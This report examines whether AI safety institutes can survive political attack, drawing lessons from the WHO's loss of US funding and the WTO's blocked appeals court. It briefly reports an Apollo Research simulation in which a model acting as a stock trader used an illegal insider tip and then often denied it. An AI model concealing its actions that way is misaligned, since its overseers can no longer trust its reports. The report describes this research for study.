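# Will AI safety institutions survive politicization and organized delegitimation campaigns?

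## AI safety institutions and what it means for one to survive

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain founded the first institute in November 2023, during an international summit on AI safety. Within a year, the United States, Japan, Singapore and France had either set one up or given the job to an existing agency. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that the state should do this work because companies test their own models to no common standard, and because answering national security questions requires secret knowledge that only governments hold.

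Critics now accuse AI safety institutions of partisanship, alarmism, and serving the companies whose models they test. The American institute lost two directors in 2026 and lost permission to publish many of its findings. Whether it has survived depends on what counts as survival, which depends on what an institute is for.

### How an institute tests a model

An AI safety institute's work depends on access to models. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, picks models that look likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power that went into training as a rough guide. Where they can, staff begin testing before the public release, which is known as pre-deployment testing.

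An ordinary user's account is not enough for this. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work, the staff asked developers for a "helpful only" version of each model, meaning one without the training to refuse harmful requests. They also wanted to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, to train the model further themselves, and to talk regularly with the company's own testers. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester has learned about the refusal and nothing about what the model could explain once somebody gets past it. American practice is similar. Developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the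 US institute's parent agency.)

The tests range from quick and cheap to very slow. Automated question sets quickly cover a lot of biology, chemistry and hacking, and a second AI model grades the answers against rubrics that experts wrote. Agent tests give the model tools and a goal, often to find a hidden piece of text inside a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists try by hand to coax dangerous help out of the model. Human uplift studies are the slowest, and compare how well people perform a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as web search.

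In 2024 the UK institute was piloting a tiered scheme to fit its testing into the time companies allow. A round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including checks and a report. A worrying result triggered another week or two of manual work, and a large jump in capability triggered studies lasting several weeks. Because the release date is often close, staff design the experiments and draft the report before the model arrives.

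A clean test result does not prove that a model is safe. Testers may fail to find the prompt or software tools that would reveal a model's full ability, and the UK staff wrote that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. Their results are closer to a lower bound on what a model can do. Critics can therefore always call an institute's warnings overblown or its reassurances premature, and the science is seldom firm enough to settle the dispute.

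AI safety institutions usually report their test findings to the developer first, then to other agencies. UK staff try to report before release, while the company can still make changes, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the use of these findings to strengthen safeguards. In the United States, evaluators from across government can join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies.

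Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. The AI Safety Institute (2024) promised to publish only "a select portion" of its results, and it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming. A recent case shows the whole process working. On 1 December 2026 the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, told organisations to reassess their resilience. The testers had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the model can do but is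 little evidence of what a member of the public could get it to do.

### Access by permission

Almost none of the institutes' access to AI models rests on a legal right. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, said in 2024 that it was "not a regulator" and was not responsible for release decisions. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* still refers to "voluntary collaborations". The American remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also provides for "voluntary agreements" with developers. A company can decline testing, offer a shorter testing window, or withhold the version without safeguards, and the institute cannot penalize it.

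The terms can also change with the administration. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing on updated terms, which NIST said reflected the Trump administration's priorities. Outsiders can't always see the terms. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

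Companies agree to testing partly because it is useful to them. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that some developers said they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work. That evidence is anecdotal, and goodwill in Washington and London presumably matters too. An institute of this kind needs continued support from both the developers who supply the models and the politicians who fund it.

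### The main bodies

The US AI Safety Institute was set up inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and remains there. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its remit centres on hacking, biological and chemical dangers, but it also assesses rival countries' systems and, beyond testing, guards American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation.

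The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is much larger than its American counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the American budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller funding gap, with the UK institute receiving almost six times as much money and employing more than three times as many staff.

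The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception to the general reliance on voluntary cooperation because it also enforces the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and access to models, require measures against risk, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also request that a developer withdraw a model from the market. It can commission outside evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

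In practice the Office is gentler than that list suggests. The European Commission prefers to begin by holding "technical compliance dialogues" with companies (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the Office probably needs the companies' cooperation nearly as much as the other institutes do.

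Private evaluators work alongside these public bodies. METR, an American nonprofit, takes no funding from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. A small part of its income comes from advising the EU AI Office. It recently assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Apollo Research, a British group, tests models for deception. For the 2023 summit, it had a model act as a stock trader in a simulation. The model traded on an illegal insider tip about 70% of the time, then often denied having had the tip.

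### Legitimacy and the attack on it

The vocabulary for what is happening to these bodies comes mostly from the study of international organizations. In *The legitimacy and legitimation of international organizations* (2019), Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn start from authority, a recognized right to make decisions or interpretations in some area. Legitimacy is the belief, among the people who matter to a body, that it exercises its authority appropriately. Legitimation and delegitimation are public efforts to strengthen or weaken that belief. Tallberg and Zürn look for the sources of the belief in how much authority the body has, the procedures it follows, and how well it performs.

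On this definition, legitimacy depends on how an audience sees an institute, so a careful institute can lose it while a bad one keeps it, for instance by going easy on the firms it tests (regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the companies it oversees instead of the public). Which audience holds the view also matters. A court that litigants despise can still issue judgments, but an institute that developers despise may stop receiving models. Because an institute has little authority, it depends more than most public bodies on what people think of its procedures and competence.

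Delegitimation is organized when actors coordinate it and back it with money, law or official power. It can come from an institution's own members as well as from declared enemies. In *Legitimacy Politics*, Dellmuth and Tallberg observe that member governments attack international organizations over unpopular policies but also endorse them, sometimes to protect the wider system of cooperation.

"Politicization" can mean growing public dispute over a body, as more people notice it and disagree about it more loudly. This often happens because the body has become important, and it can bring out defenders as well as attackers. The word can also mean partisan control of a body's staff, findings or mandate. Critics of the US institute's position had this second meaning in mind in November 2026, after two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute had been asked to report informally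 to a White House office. Partisan control can arrive with hardly any public dispute, which is partly why it is hard to resist.

### Telling criticism from a campaign

Public bodies need critics, and an institute that dismissed every complaint as delegitimation would deserve to lose its standing. Three tests help to tell the two apart:

- Does the complaint concern particular practices, or the body's right to exist?
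- Do separate actors coordinate it, with money, law or office behind them?
- Would any reform satisfy the people complaining?

Coordination alone is the weakest evidence of a delegitimation campaign, since fifty scientists who sign a letter have also coordinated. The critics' response to reform is the most telling evidence, but it takes the longest to gather because the institution must first make the changes they demanded.

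The Centre for Future Generations' 2024 comparison is hard to classify as criticism or attack. One of its headings declared that the EU AI Office "is not an AI Safety Institute". More than 104 days after its launch, the Office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist, while the British had published a progress report by day 81. The Centre suggested that the Office might do better to stick to enforcing the law and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution. This is severe criticism rather than an attack. Although it resembles an attack in questioning whether the Office should be doing half of its job, it names changes that would meet the complaint, and there is no sign of coordination behind it, only one think tank's desk research and interviews.

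But someone who opposed all testing of AI models could quote the same brief word for word. The tests for a delegitimation campaign therefore have to apply to the people using an argument and to what they do with it. These tests don't determine whether the argument is right, because a campaign can rest on an accurate complaint.

### Four levels of survival

An institute can lose a great deal and still have a website. It helps to separate four levels:

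1. Existence: the body still has a legal or administrative basis, under whatever name.
2. Mandate: it may still do the work its founders gave it.
3. Capacity: it keeps its staff, its money and its independence.
4. Influence: its findings change what developers, officials or the public decide.

Hollowing out means removing an institution's capacity or influence while it formally still exists. The plainest example is the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), in effect its appeals court. It still exists under the treaty that created it, but it decides no cases because the United States has blocked every new appointment and the last judge's term ended in 2020.

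The US institute is a less clear case. It exists, and its written mandate is long. Its capacity is plainly poor, with $10 million a year and no permanent director in November 2026. As for influence, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a newspaper report that officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews. NIST still lists draft guidance from the institute and an item on a Chinese model released in August. But a hospital choosing a model or a legislator writing a bill cannot act on a review that stays inside the government, so the institute has lost its influence on them. It may still have influence inside the government, though outsiders have no good way to check. Some people argue that working closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

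### Older bodies under attack

The AI institutes are about three years old, too young to show how such pressure plays out over time. The World Health Organization (WHO), the WTO and the International Criminal Court (ICC) have longer records. Each produces findings or rulings that powerful governments sometimes dislike, and the United States has attacked each in a different way. It withdrew its membership and money from the WHO. At the WTO it used a veto point, a step at which one actor can stop a body from working. It put sanctions on ICC officials. The three also depend on cooperation they cannot compel, much as an AI institute does. The WHO needs governments to report outbreaks, and the ICC needs them to make arrests.

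The main difference is that all three older bodies are treaty organizations. A hostile member can leave, withhold funding or obstruct the work, but it cannot abolish the organization alone, and the remaining members can continue the work without it under a parallel agreement. The US and UK institutes each belong to a single government, which created them by executive decision and could close them the same way, and they have no other members to step in. The EU AI Office falls somewhere between, since it rests on a law that the Commission cannot repeal by itself. The older bodies' experience of pressure on staff and budgets therefore probably applies to all the AI institutes, while their experience of rescue by fellow members applies mainly to the European one.

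## The World Health Organization after two US withdrawals

The WHO, founded in 1948, is the United Nations agency for health. It sets medical standards, advises governments and coordinates the response to outbreaks. The United States was usually its largest donor. President Trump has tried twice to withdraw the country from the WHO. His first attempt, in 2020, did not take effect before his term ended. After the second, in 2025, the WHO cut its planned core budget by a fifth and began reducing its staff by nearly a quarter.

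### The charges of 2020

On 14 April 2020, Trump suspended American funding for the WHO pending a review. He blamed the agency for "severely mismanaging and covering up the spread of the coronavirus", as the Congressional Research Service reported in *U.S. Funding to the World Health Organization (WHO)* (2020). He also accused it of deferring to China, where the outbreak began. In July, his administration gave formal notice of withdrawal. The United States must give a year's notice to leave, so the withdrawal had not taken effect when Biden became president in January 2021. He cancelled it and restored the funding.

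The WHO denies that it was slow. In a January 2026 statement, it said that it asked China for more information on 31 December 2019, immediately after the first reports from Wuhan (WHO, 2026). It declared an international emergency, its highest level of alarm, on 30 January 2020, when countries other than China had reported fewer than 100 cases and no deaths.

An independent panel that the WHO set up at its members' request was less generous. Its report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one. This gives some support to the charge that the WHO was slow. But the panel also called February 2020 a lost month because many governments did little after the WHO raised the alarm, and a delay in the warning matters less if governments don't act on it.

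The charge of deference is harder to judge. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General since 2017, publicly praised China's openness in January 2020, which looks bad in hindsight. But the WHO depended on China for its information and had no right to send investigators to Wuhan uninvited. The panel did not find a cover-up, and it wanted members to give the agency that right, along with the power to publish outbreak information without a government's approval.

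Other complaints are older and come from the WHO's supporters as well as its opponents. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), a history from an American health policy research group, lists a cumbersome, decentralized structure and a remit that has grown much faster than its core funding. The WHO is also a technical agency that doubles as a forum where governments argue over divisive health issues. Many of the members who want these problems fixed also want the WHO to continue.

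### The second withdrawal

Trump ordered the second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The government stopped all payments, recalled its staff from WHO offices and left the agency's committees, according to *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, a fact sheet from the US health department. The fact sheet cites the handling of COVID-19, a lack of independence, and a "persistent refusal to implement necessary reforms". The last charge is overstated, since members had begun to overhaul the agency's funding in 2022 and approved revised rules for health emergencies in May 2024.

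A year later, on 22 January 2026, the administration declared the exit complete. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. issued a *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* that day, accusing the WHO of pursuing an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests" and calling it "beyond repair". No reform could satisfy critics who believe the WHO is beyond repair, which suggests a delegitimation campaign more than ordinary criticism.

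Whether the United States has legally left is in dispute. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it first met its financial obligations for the current year. It owes about $280 million in dues for 2024 and 2025, so the WHO still counts it as a member, as Health Policy Watch explained in *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* (2026).

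The other members have avoided a confrontation. When the WHO's 34-member Executive Board took up the American withdrawal in February 2026, only Israel spoke about it, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In May a committee of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all the members, agreed without debate to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the debt remained unpaid. The same resolution covered nine developing countries that were behind on their dues.

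Treating a departed superpower as a member in arrears has worked before. Seven Soviet-bloc states tried to leave the WHO in 1949 and 1950. The WHO refused to accept their exit, listed them as "inactive", and let them resume a few years later for a fraction of what they owed, with no new accession process. A future American president could presumably bring the United States back the same way.

Argentina announced its own departure in 2025, also objecting to outside interference in its health policy. It has no reserved right to leave, so it relies on the general law of treaties. *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* (Think Global Health, 2026) reports that Tedros advised members not to accept the notice as effective and that the Executive Board overruled him. The Assembly then settled on a text that took note of Argentina's letter and left its status open. *World Health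 Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) describes a day of bargaining between Norway and Paraguay over the wording. The League, a party in Italy's governing coalition, called for the country to leave too, but Italy stayed. In March 2026 KFF still counted 193 members without the United States, so there has been no mass departure.

### The campaign against the pandemic agreement

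WHO members began negotiating a new treaty on pandemics in 2021, and a separate campaign formed to oppose it. Its opponents mainly claimed that the treaty would transfer national sovereignty to the WHO, which could then impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates. Elon Musk wrote in March 2023 that countries should not cede authority to the agency. In May 2024, all 49 Republican senators urged Biden to reject the treaty and the WHO's revised rules for health emergencies. Trump declared in his January 2025 withdrawal order that neither would bind the United States.

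The claim misstates the text of the agreement that members adopted, which gives the WHO's secretariat no authority to change a country's laws or policies, or to require lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. The agreement would place duties on the states that ratify it, as any treaty does. A government may reasonably decide that it doesn't want those duties, but that is a reason not to ratify, and every country remained free not to.

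The campaign also failed to stop the vote. In May 2025, 124 countries voted for the agreement in committee, none voted against, and eleven abstained, including Italy, Poland, Israel, Russia, Slovakia and Iran. The full Assembly then adopted it by consensus (WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025)). The United States and Argentina took no part.

The agreement still isn't in force because members have to finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which has little to do with lockdowns. The annex would set the terms on which countries hand over samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines, tests and drugs in return. African governments and the European Union have proposed rival systems. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), they differ on where the samples and data should be kept, who may share them, and when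 a company that uses them starts to owe something. Members also disagree on whether the annex should include full standard contracts or only minimum terms, which would leave the WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer.

In May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. In November they reaffirmed the new deadline of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The governments holding up the agreement are therefore mostly ones that want it. The sovereignty campaign probably did its damage instead by helping to keep the United States and its large drug industry outside whatever system emerges.

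### Where the WHO's money comes from

The WHO has two main kinds of income. Assessed contributions are membership dues, which the Assembly sets for each country according to its income and population. The WHO can spend most of this money as it sees fit. Voluntary contributions come from governments, foundations and other donors, who usually earmark them for particular projects.

Voluntary money rose from 20% of the WHO's budget in 1950 to 80% by 2017, Tedros told the 2026 Assembly, according to a daily brief by the People's Health Movement (2026), an advocacy network. So the WHO has become a large organization with a small income of its own. It can have plenty of money for polio and still be unable to pay the people who watch for new outbreaks.

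The United States owed 22% of all WHO dues, the maximum rate, and its dues and voluntary contributions together made up 15.6% of the WHO's revenue in 2022–23. HHS says the country recently averaged $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million a year in voluntary contributions. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday gave a lower expected total for 2024–25, $958 million over the two years.

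### One budget before and after

The WHO budgets in two-year periods, and the second withdrawal came in the middle of one. Members had approved $6,834 million for 2024–25, including $4,968 million for the base budget, which covers the agency's regular work. Polio eradication, emergency operations and a few special programmes have separate budgets.

WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that the withdrawal announcement ended several American grants with $259 million still unspent. Of that, $125 million had been meant for base programmes, $100 million for emergencies and most of the rest for polio. WHO also stopped expecting America's unpaid dues, which lowered its forecast of total members' dues from $1,148 million to $887 million. Together the two losses came to about $520 million, or some 8% of the total budget.

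The 8% loss was harder for the WHO to absorb than it looked on paper. In March 2025 the WHO had found, or expected to find, 96% of the money for its base budget, which left a gap of $210 million, but it forecast a shortfall of $317 million for salaries alone. The dues paid for staff, and the WHO couldn't use a donor's tuberculosis grant to cover salaries instead. Emergency savings, mainly on travel, hiring and purchasing, were worth about $148 million in 2025.

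The WHO had planned a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27 but asked members for $4.2 billion.

| | 2024–25 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $6.8 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Base budget | $5.0 billion | $4.2 billion (first plan: $5.3 billion) |
| Money found for the base budget | $4.6 billion, 15 months in | about $3.8 billion, 5 months in |
| Remaining gap in the base budget | $210 million, counting expected donations | $420 million |

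The widely quoted 21% cut to the base budget is relative to the abandoned plan. The new base budget is about 15% below the previous one, before adjusting for inflation.

The United States is only partly responsible for this. Germany halved its contribution, and the WHO was already spending more than it took in before Trump returned to office. WHO's *Audited financial statements 2024* (2025) report spending of $3,763 million against revenue of $3,172 million in 2024, and attribute the difference to contributions received in earlier years. Spending exceeded revenue again in 2025, by about 10%. The WHO would probably have made some cuts anyway, though not this large or this fast.

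### What the WHO and its members did in response

The WHO began its most useful defence, a shift towards funding from members' dues, before the second US withdrawal. In January 2021, the month Biden reversed the first withdrawal, the Executive Board set up a working group on the agency's finances. In 2022 members agreed to raise dues in steps until they covered half of the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. The first 20% increase came with the 2024–25 budget. Members approved a second in May 2025, four months after Trump ordered the second withdrawal, when many of them were short of money (WHO (2025)).

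The second increase should bring in another $90 million a year, according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*. That is $180 million over two years, or about two-thirds of the $261 million in American dues that the WHO had written off. The members have not agreed to replace any of the lost donations.

Member states also have to pay what they owe. The WHO collected only 70% of its dues for 2025. The US accounted for about three-quarters of the missing $184 million, but 46 other members had also failed to pay within the year, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* (2026).

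The WHO looked for new donors as well. In 2024 it launched its first "investment round", a joint appeal for pledges, to raise $7 billion for 2025–28. By March 2026 it had $3.8 billion. It also shrank its headquarters from 11 divisions to six, moved some disease surveillance to Germany, and stopped leading certain clinical trials.

Tedros credits the 2022 dues reform with stabilizing the agency (APA News' *WHO chief calls for new global health architecture amid crisis*). The reform helped, but the WHO balanced its budget mainly by cutting its work. Some evidence supports his claim. The WHO had secured $2.6 billion of its $4.2 billion base budget by May 2025, before the budget period started, and 90% a year later. However, Health Policy Watch's *Tedros* notes that part of the 90% was pledges rather than cash, and it is easier to fund most of a budget after cutting it by a fifth.

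The Center for Global Development, a think tank, is more pessimistic. Its *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* (2026) points out that dues had fallen to 17% of the base budget, although the plan was to raise them towards 50%, and that donors now place 91% of voluntary money under the tightest category of restriction. It also argues that the WHO was wrong to cut headquarters, which does the global work that no country can do alone, more deeply than the regional and country offices. African governments, by contrast, warned the Assembly against weakening the country offices. The WHO needs the support of both groups, which may explain why the cuts follow no very clear strategy.

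Public rebuttal seems to have achieved the least. In a January 2026 statement, the WHO answered the American charges point by point, saying, for example, that it had recommended masks and vaccines during the pandemic but never mandates or lockdowns. This was a fair answer to Rubio and Kennedy's complaint about "WHO-driven restrictions". But neither the United States nor Argentina has changed course, and the members who voted for higher dues did so eight months before the statement.

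### Survival on four levels

The WHO's existence is not in doubt. Its largest donor left, and the other members responded by raising their own dues.

Its mandate is also intact and has grown on paper. The revised emergency rules took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejects them. The pandemic agreement would add to them if members finish the annex. In May 2026 the Assembly asked the WHO to host a review of how the world's health organizations fit together. The Center for Global Development thinks members severely weakened the review before it began, because the resolution setting it up bars it from proposing changes to organizations' mandates.

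Capacity is where the WHO has lost most. By 13 March 2026, 2,507 people had left, 1,232 of them because the WHO abolished their posts, according to Sassmannshausen (2026), in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*. The workforce had shrunk by 9.4% by December 2025, and the WHO expected the total reduction to approach a quarter by the middle of 2026. (KFF dates a cut of similar size to the first half of 2025, which the WHO's own figures don't support.)

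The cuts coincided with an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda, which became an international emergency on 17 May 2026, the day before the Assembly opened. The WHO's contingency fund, which pays for the first days of a response, held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million, and its emergency operations were $553 million short. Six months later the emergency was still in force, and cases had more than doubled in three months, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026). It would be unfair to blame the WHO's budget for the spread of Ebola without better evidence, because aid cuts by the United States and other Western countries also weakened health services in many African countries. But the British government, which still supports the WHO, told the Executive Board in May that it feared the emergency programme did not have enough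 resources.

Influence is the hardest level to score. Governments still make collective decisions through the WHO. The May 2026 Assembly, the first without an American delegation, adopted more than 20 decisions and 13 resolutions, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* (2026). Some US states are seeking their own partnerships with the agency. But the WHO has lost nearly all its influence in Washington. The administration has been exploring bilateral deals for outbreak information and considering a separate global detection system. If other countries began reporting to that system first, the WHO could lose the early information its warnings depend on, which higher dues would not replace.

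On 18 and 19 November 2026, candidates to succeed Tedros held their first public forum in Geneva. The Assembly is due to choose among them in May 2027, vote on the next increase in dues and consider the annex to the pandemic agreement. The United States will lose its vote at that meeting unless it pays what it owes.

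## The World Trade Organization's blocked appeals court

The United States attacked the WHO by leaving it, but it stayed in the WTO and used its rights as a member to stop the appeals court, called the Appellate Body, from working. The WTO, founded in 1995, administers the rules of trade among its 166 members and settles disputes about them. The Appellate Body has been unable to decide appeals since December 2019, although 132 members are asking for it to be restored.

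### How a trade dispute works

A dispute starts when one government accuses another of breaking WTO rules, say by charging a higher tariff than it promised. The two governments must first hold consultations. If these fail, the complainant can ask for a panel, normally three trade specialists who sit for that case only. The defendant can refuse the first request but not the second. Brazil made a first request in November 2026, over extra American duties of 25% and 12.5%, and the United States refused it, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

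Either side can appeal the legal reasoning in the panel's report to the Appellate Body. The treaty provides for seven judges on four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them hear each appeal. The ruling then goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members, which adopts it unless every member agrees not to. Blocking a ruling would require the winner's agreement, so in practice rulings always pass. If the loser doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the committee can authorize the winner to retaliate, usually with tariffs worth about as much as the trade it is losing.

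Before 1995 a government could block a case against itself, and American negotiators pushed for this automatic system to remove that option (Pelc, 2024, *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*). Canada, the EU and Japan then asked for an appeals stage as a safeguard against bad panel reports. The United States was less keen and accepted it on the understanding that appeals would be for "extraordinary cases", but governments were soon appealing most of their losses.

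A single government cannot veto a ruling, but it can block the appointment of a judge. Members choose the judges by consensus, so one objection leaves a seat empty.

### How the seats emptied

The conflict began before Trump. Congress never liked the idea of an international tribunal reviewing American policy, and in 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for the South Korean judge. The first Trump administration then refused every appointment. By October 2019 the United States had rejected over a dozen proposals to start filling the vacancies, according to *United States Continues to Block New Appellate Body Members* (2019). On 10 December 2019 two of the last three judges finished their terms, leaving one judge when an appeal requires three.

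President Biden kept the block in place, and so has the second Trump administration. In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for the 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO begin choosing judges, and the United States again said no. Zaccaria (2023) found in *Institutional leadership during tough times* that the WTO's leaders had too little authority to do much in response.

### The American case against the court

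In February 2020 the Office of the US Trade Representative, or USTR, set out its grievances in a 174-page report. It accused the Appellate Body of adding to American obligations and reducing American rights, which the treaty forbids. Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five more specific complaints:

- The judges ignored the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals.
- Judges whose terms had ended stayed on to finish their cases.
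- The judges gave opinions on questions that they didn't need to answer.
- They reviewed the meaning of members' domestic laws, although appeals are supposed to cover only WTO law.
- They expected panels to treat their past rulings as precedent.

The complaints about procedure are largely accurate. The Appellate Body missed its deadlines, often by a lot, and judges stayed on after their terms ended. It is less clear that this did much harm, and the American refusal to fill seats must have made the delays worse.

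Whether the court's rulings should bind later panels is a harder question. The treaty gives WTO members, not judges, the final say on what the rules mean, and binding precedent takes some of that power away. But exporters and governments need to know what the rules are, and a court that decided the same question differently each time would be little use to them.

Washington's most important charge against the Appellate Body is overreach, and the rulings on a method called zeroing are an example. A government may impose extra duties on "dumped" goods, which a foreign firm sells abroad for less than it charges at home. Suppose a firm charges $100 at home and sells one item in America for $90 and another for $110. Its average price in America is also $100, so on average it isn't dumping. With zeroing, American officials count the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero instead of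 minus $10, so they find $10 of dumping on $200 of sales and can charge a duty of 5%. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the practice. The United States thought it had negotiated wording in the anti-dumping agreement to protect its methods, so it saw the rulings as judges taking away what its negotiators had won.

A reasonable lawyer could side with the United States on zeroing. It is less clear that the Appellate Body habitually overreached. American officials say they have found 56 examples between 2000 and 2019, but the United States was often the defendant, so it is not a neutral judge of the rulings against it. Still, the complaint was serious and bipartisan, and it concerned particular rulings. It had much more substance than the claim that the WHO could impose lockdowns.

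### The Walker principles

In 2019 members tried to address the complaints. David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, led informal talks and drafted a decision for the General Council, the WTO's main governing body between ministerial meetings. The draft, now known as the Walker principles, reaffirmed the 90-day deadline, restricted what departing judges could do, confined appeals to questions of law, and stated that rulings do not create precedent. *Lights Go Out at the WTOs Appellate Body* (2019), from the South Centre, a think tank that belongs to developing countries, points out that it also confirmed the anti-dumping wording that the United States cared about. The version that the WTO circulated in October 2019 also provided for a regular dialogue between members and judges, separate from any particular case.

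The United States refused, arguing in a statement reproduced in WITA's *Informal Process on Matters Related to the Functioning of the Appellate Body* (2019) that the judges were already breaking clear rules and that other members tolerated or even encouraged this. It said that repeating the rules would not help if nobody had meant to enforce them. WITA's *WTO’s Appellate Body Reform* similarly argues that the draft covered every major American concern but gave no assurance that the judges would behave differently.

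The objection is fair, since a promise to obey a deadline is worth little from a court that has ignored it for years. But the natural response would have been to propose a penalty or outside review, and the United States proposed neither. When the United States opposed the draft in December 2019, the EU complained that it had not offered "any single proposal or counterproposal of its own", according to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. opposes Appellate Body decision at WTO General Council*. A paper on reform that the United States circulated in July 2023 also contained no proposals.

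The American position has since hardened. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) argues that members should first consider "whether it is possible to achieve a reformed system." It also objects to the United States being bound by rules that Congress has not approved. Because it doubts that any reform can work, the United States is no longer bargaining over reforms. Better procedures may once have been enough to answer its complaint, but it is now difficult to name a change that would satisfy Washington.

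Pelc suggests a less principled reason. He modelled which countries gain from strong enforcement, using the trade barriers that each imposes and faces, and found that the United States does not appear to have much to gain. This would explain why American officials have been in no hurry to unblock the court, though it doesn't show what they were thinking.

### Appealing into the void

Since 2019, a losing government has been able to escape a ruling by appealing it, which trade lawyers call an "appeal into the void." Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and the appeals court has no judges, so the appeal stays pending indefinitely.

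The United States used the tactic in February 2026. China had challenged the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American law that subsidizes clean energy and pays a bonus tax credit to projects that use enough American-made materials. On 30 January a panel ruled that the bonus credits violated three WTO agreements (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). The appeals court should then have heard an appeal and issued a binding decision. If that decision upheld any of the ruling against the United States and the United States did not comply, China could have retaliated with the WTO's approval.

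Instead, the United States appealed to the empty court. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that it did so while blocking the proposal to appoint judges for the 95th time. China's ruling therefore never becomes binding, and China cannot ask for permission to retaliate. The United States loses too, because it believes the panel was wrong and a working Appellate Body might have overturned the ruling. The EU said the ruling showed the need for an appeal.

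By April 2025, governments had appealed 32 panel rulings to the Appellate Body even though it could not hear them, according to WTO figures in the Wikipedia article *Appellate Body*. The American appeal and another that Kanth describes bring the total to at least 34. The United States was a party to only 13 of the first 32 cases, so other governments have adopted the practice too.

Even the EU, which calls for the court's return every month, has appealed a ruling to the blocked court. In October 2025 a panel ruled against EU duties on stainless steel from Indonesia, and both sides appealed the following month. The EU had repeatedly asked Indonesia to agree to a different form of appeal.

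Some governments now bargain by threatening to file appeals that the blocked court cannot hear. In July 2026 a WTO panel ruled for China in a dispute over Turkish measures on electric vehicles, but the two countries have asked the WTO to wait until 17 December to adopt the panel's report while they look for a settlement.

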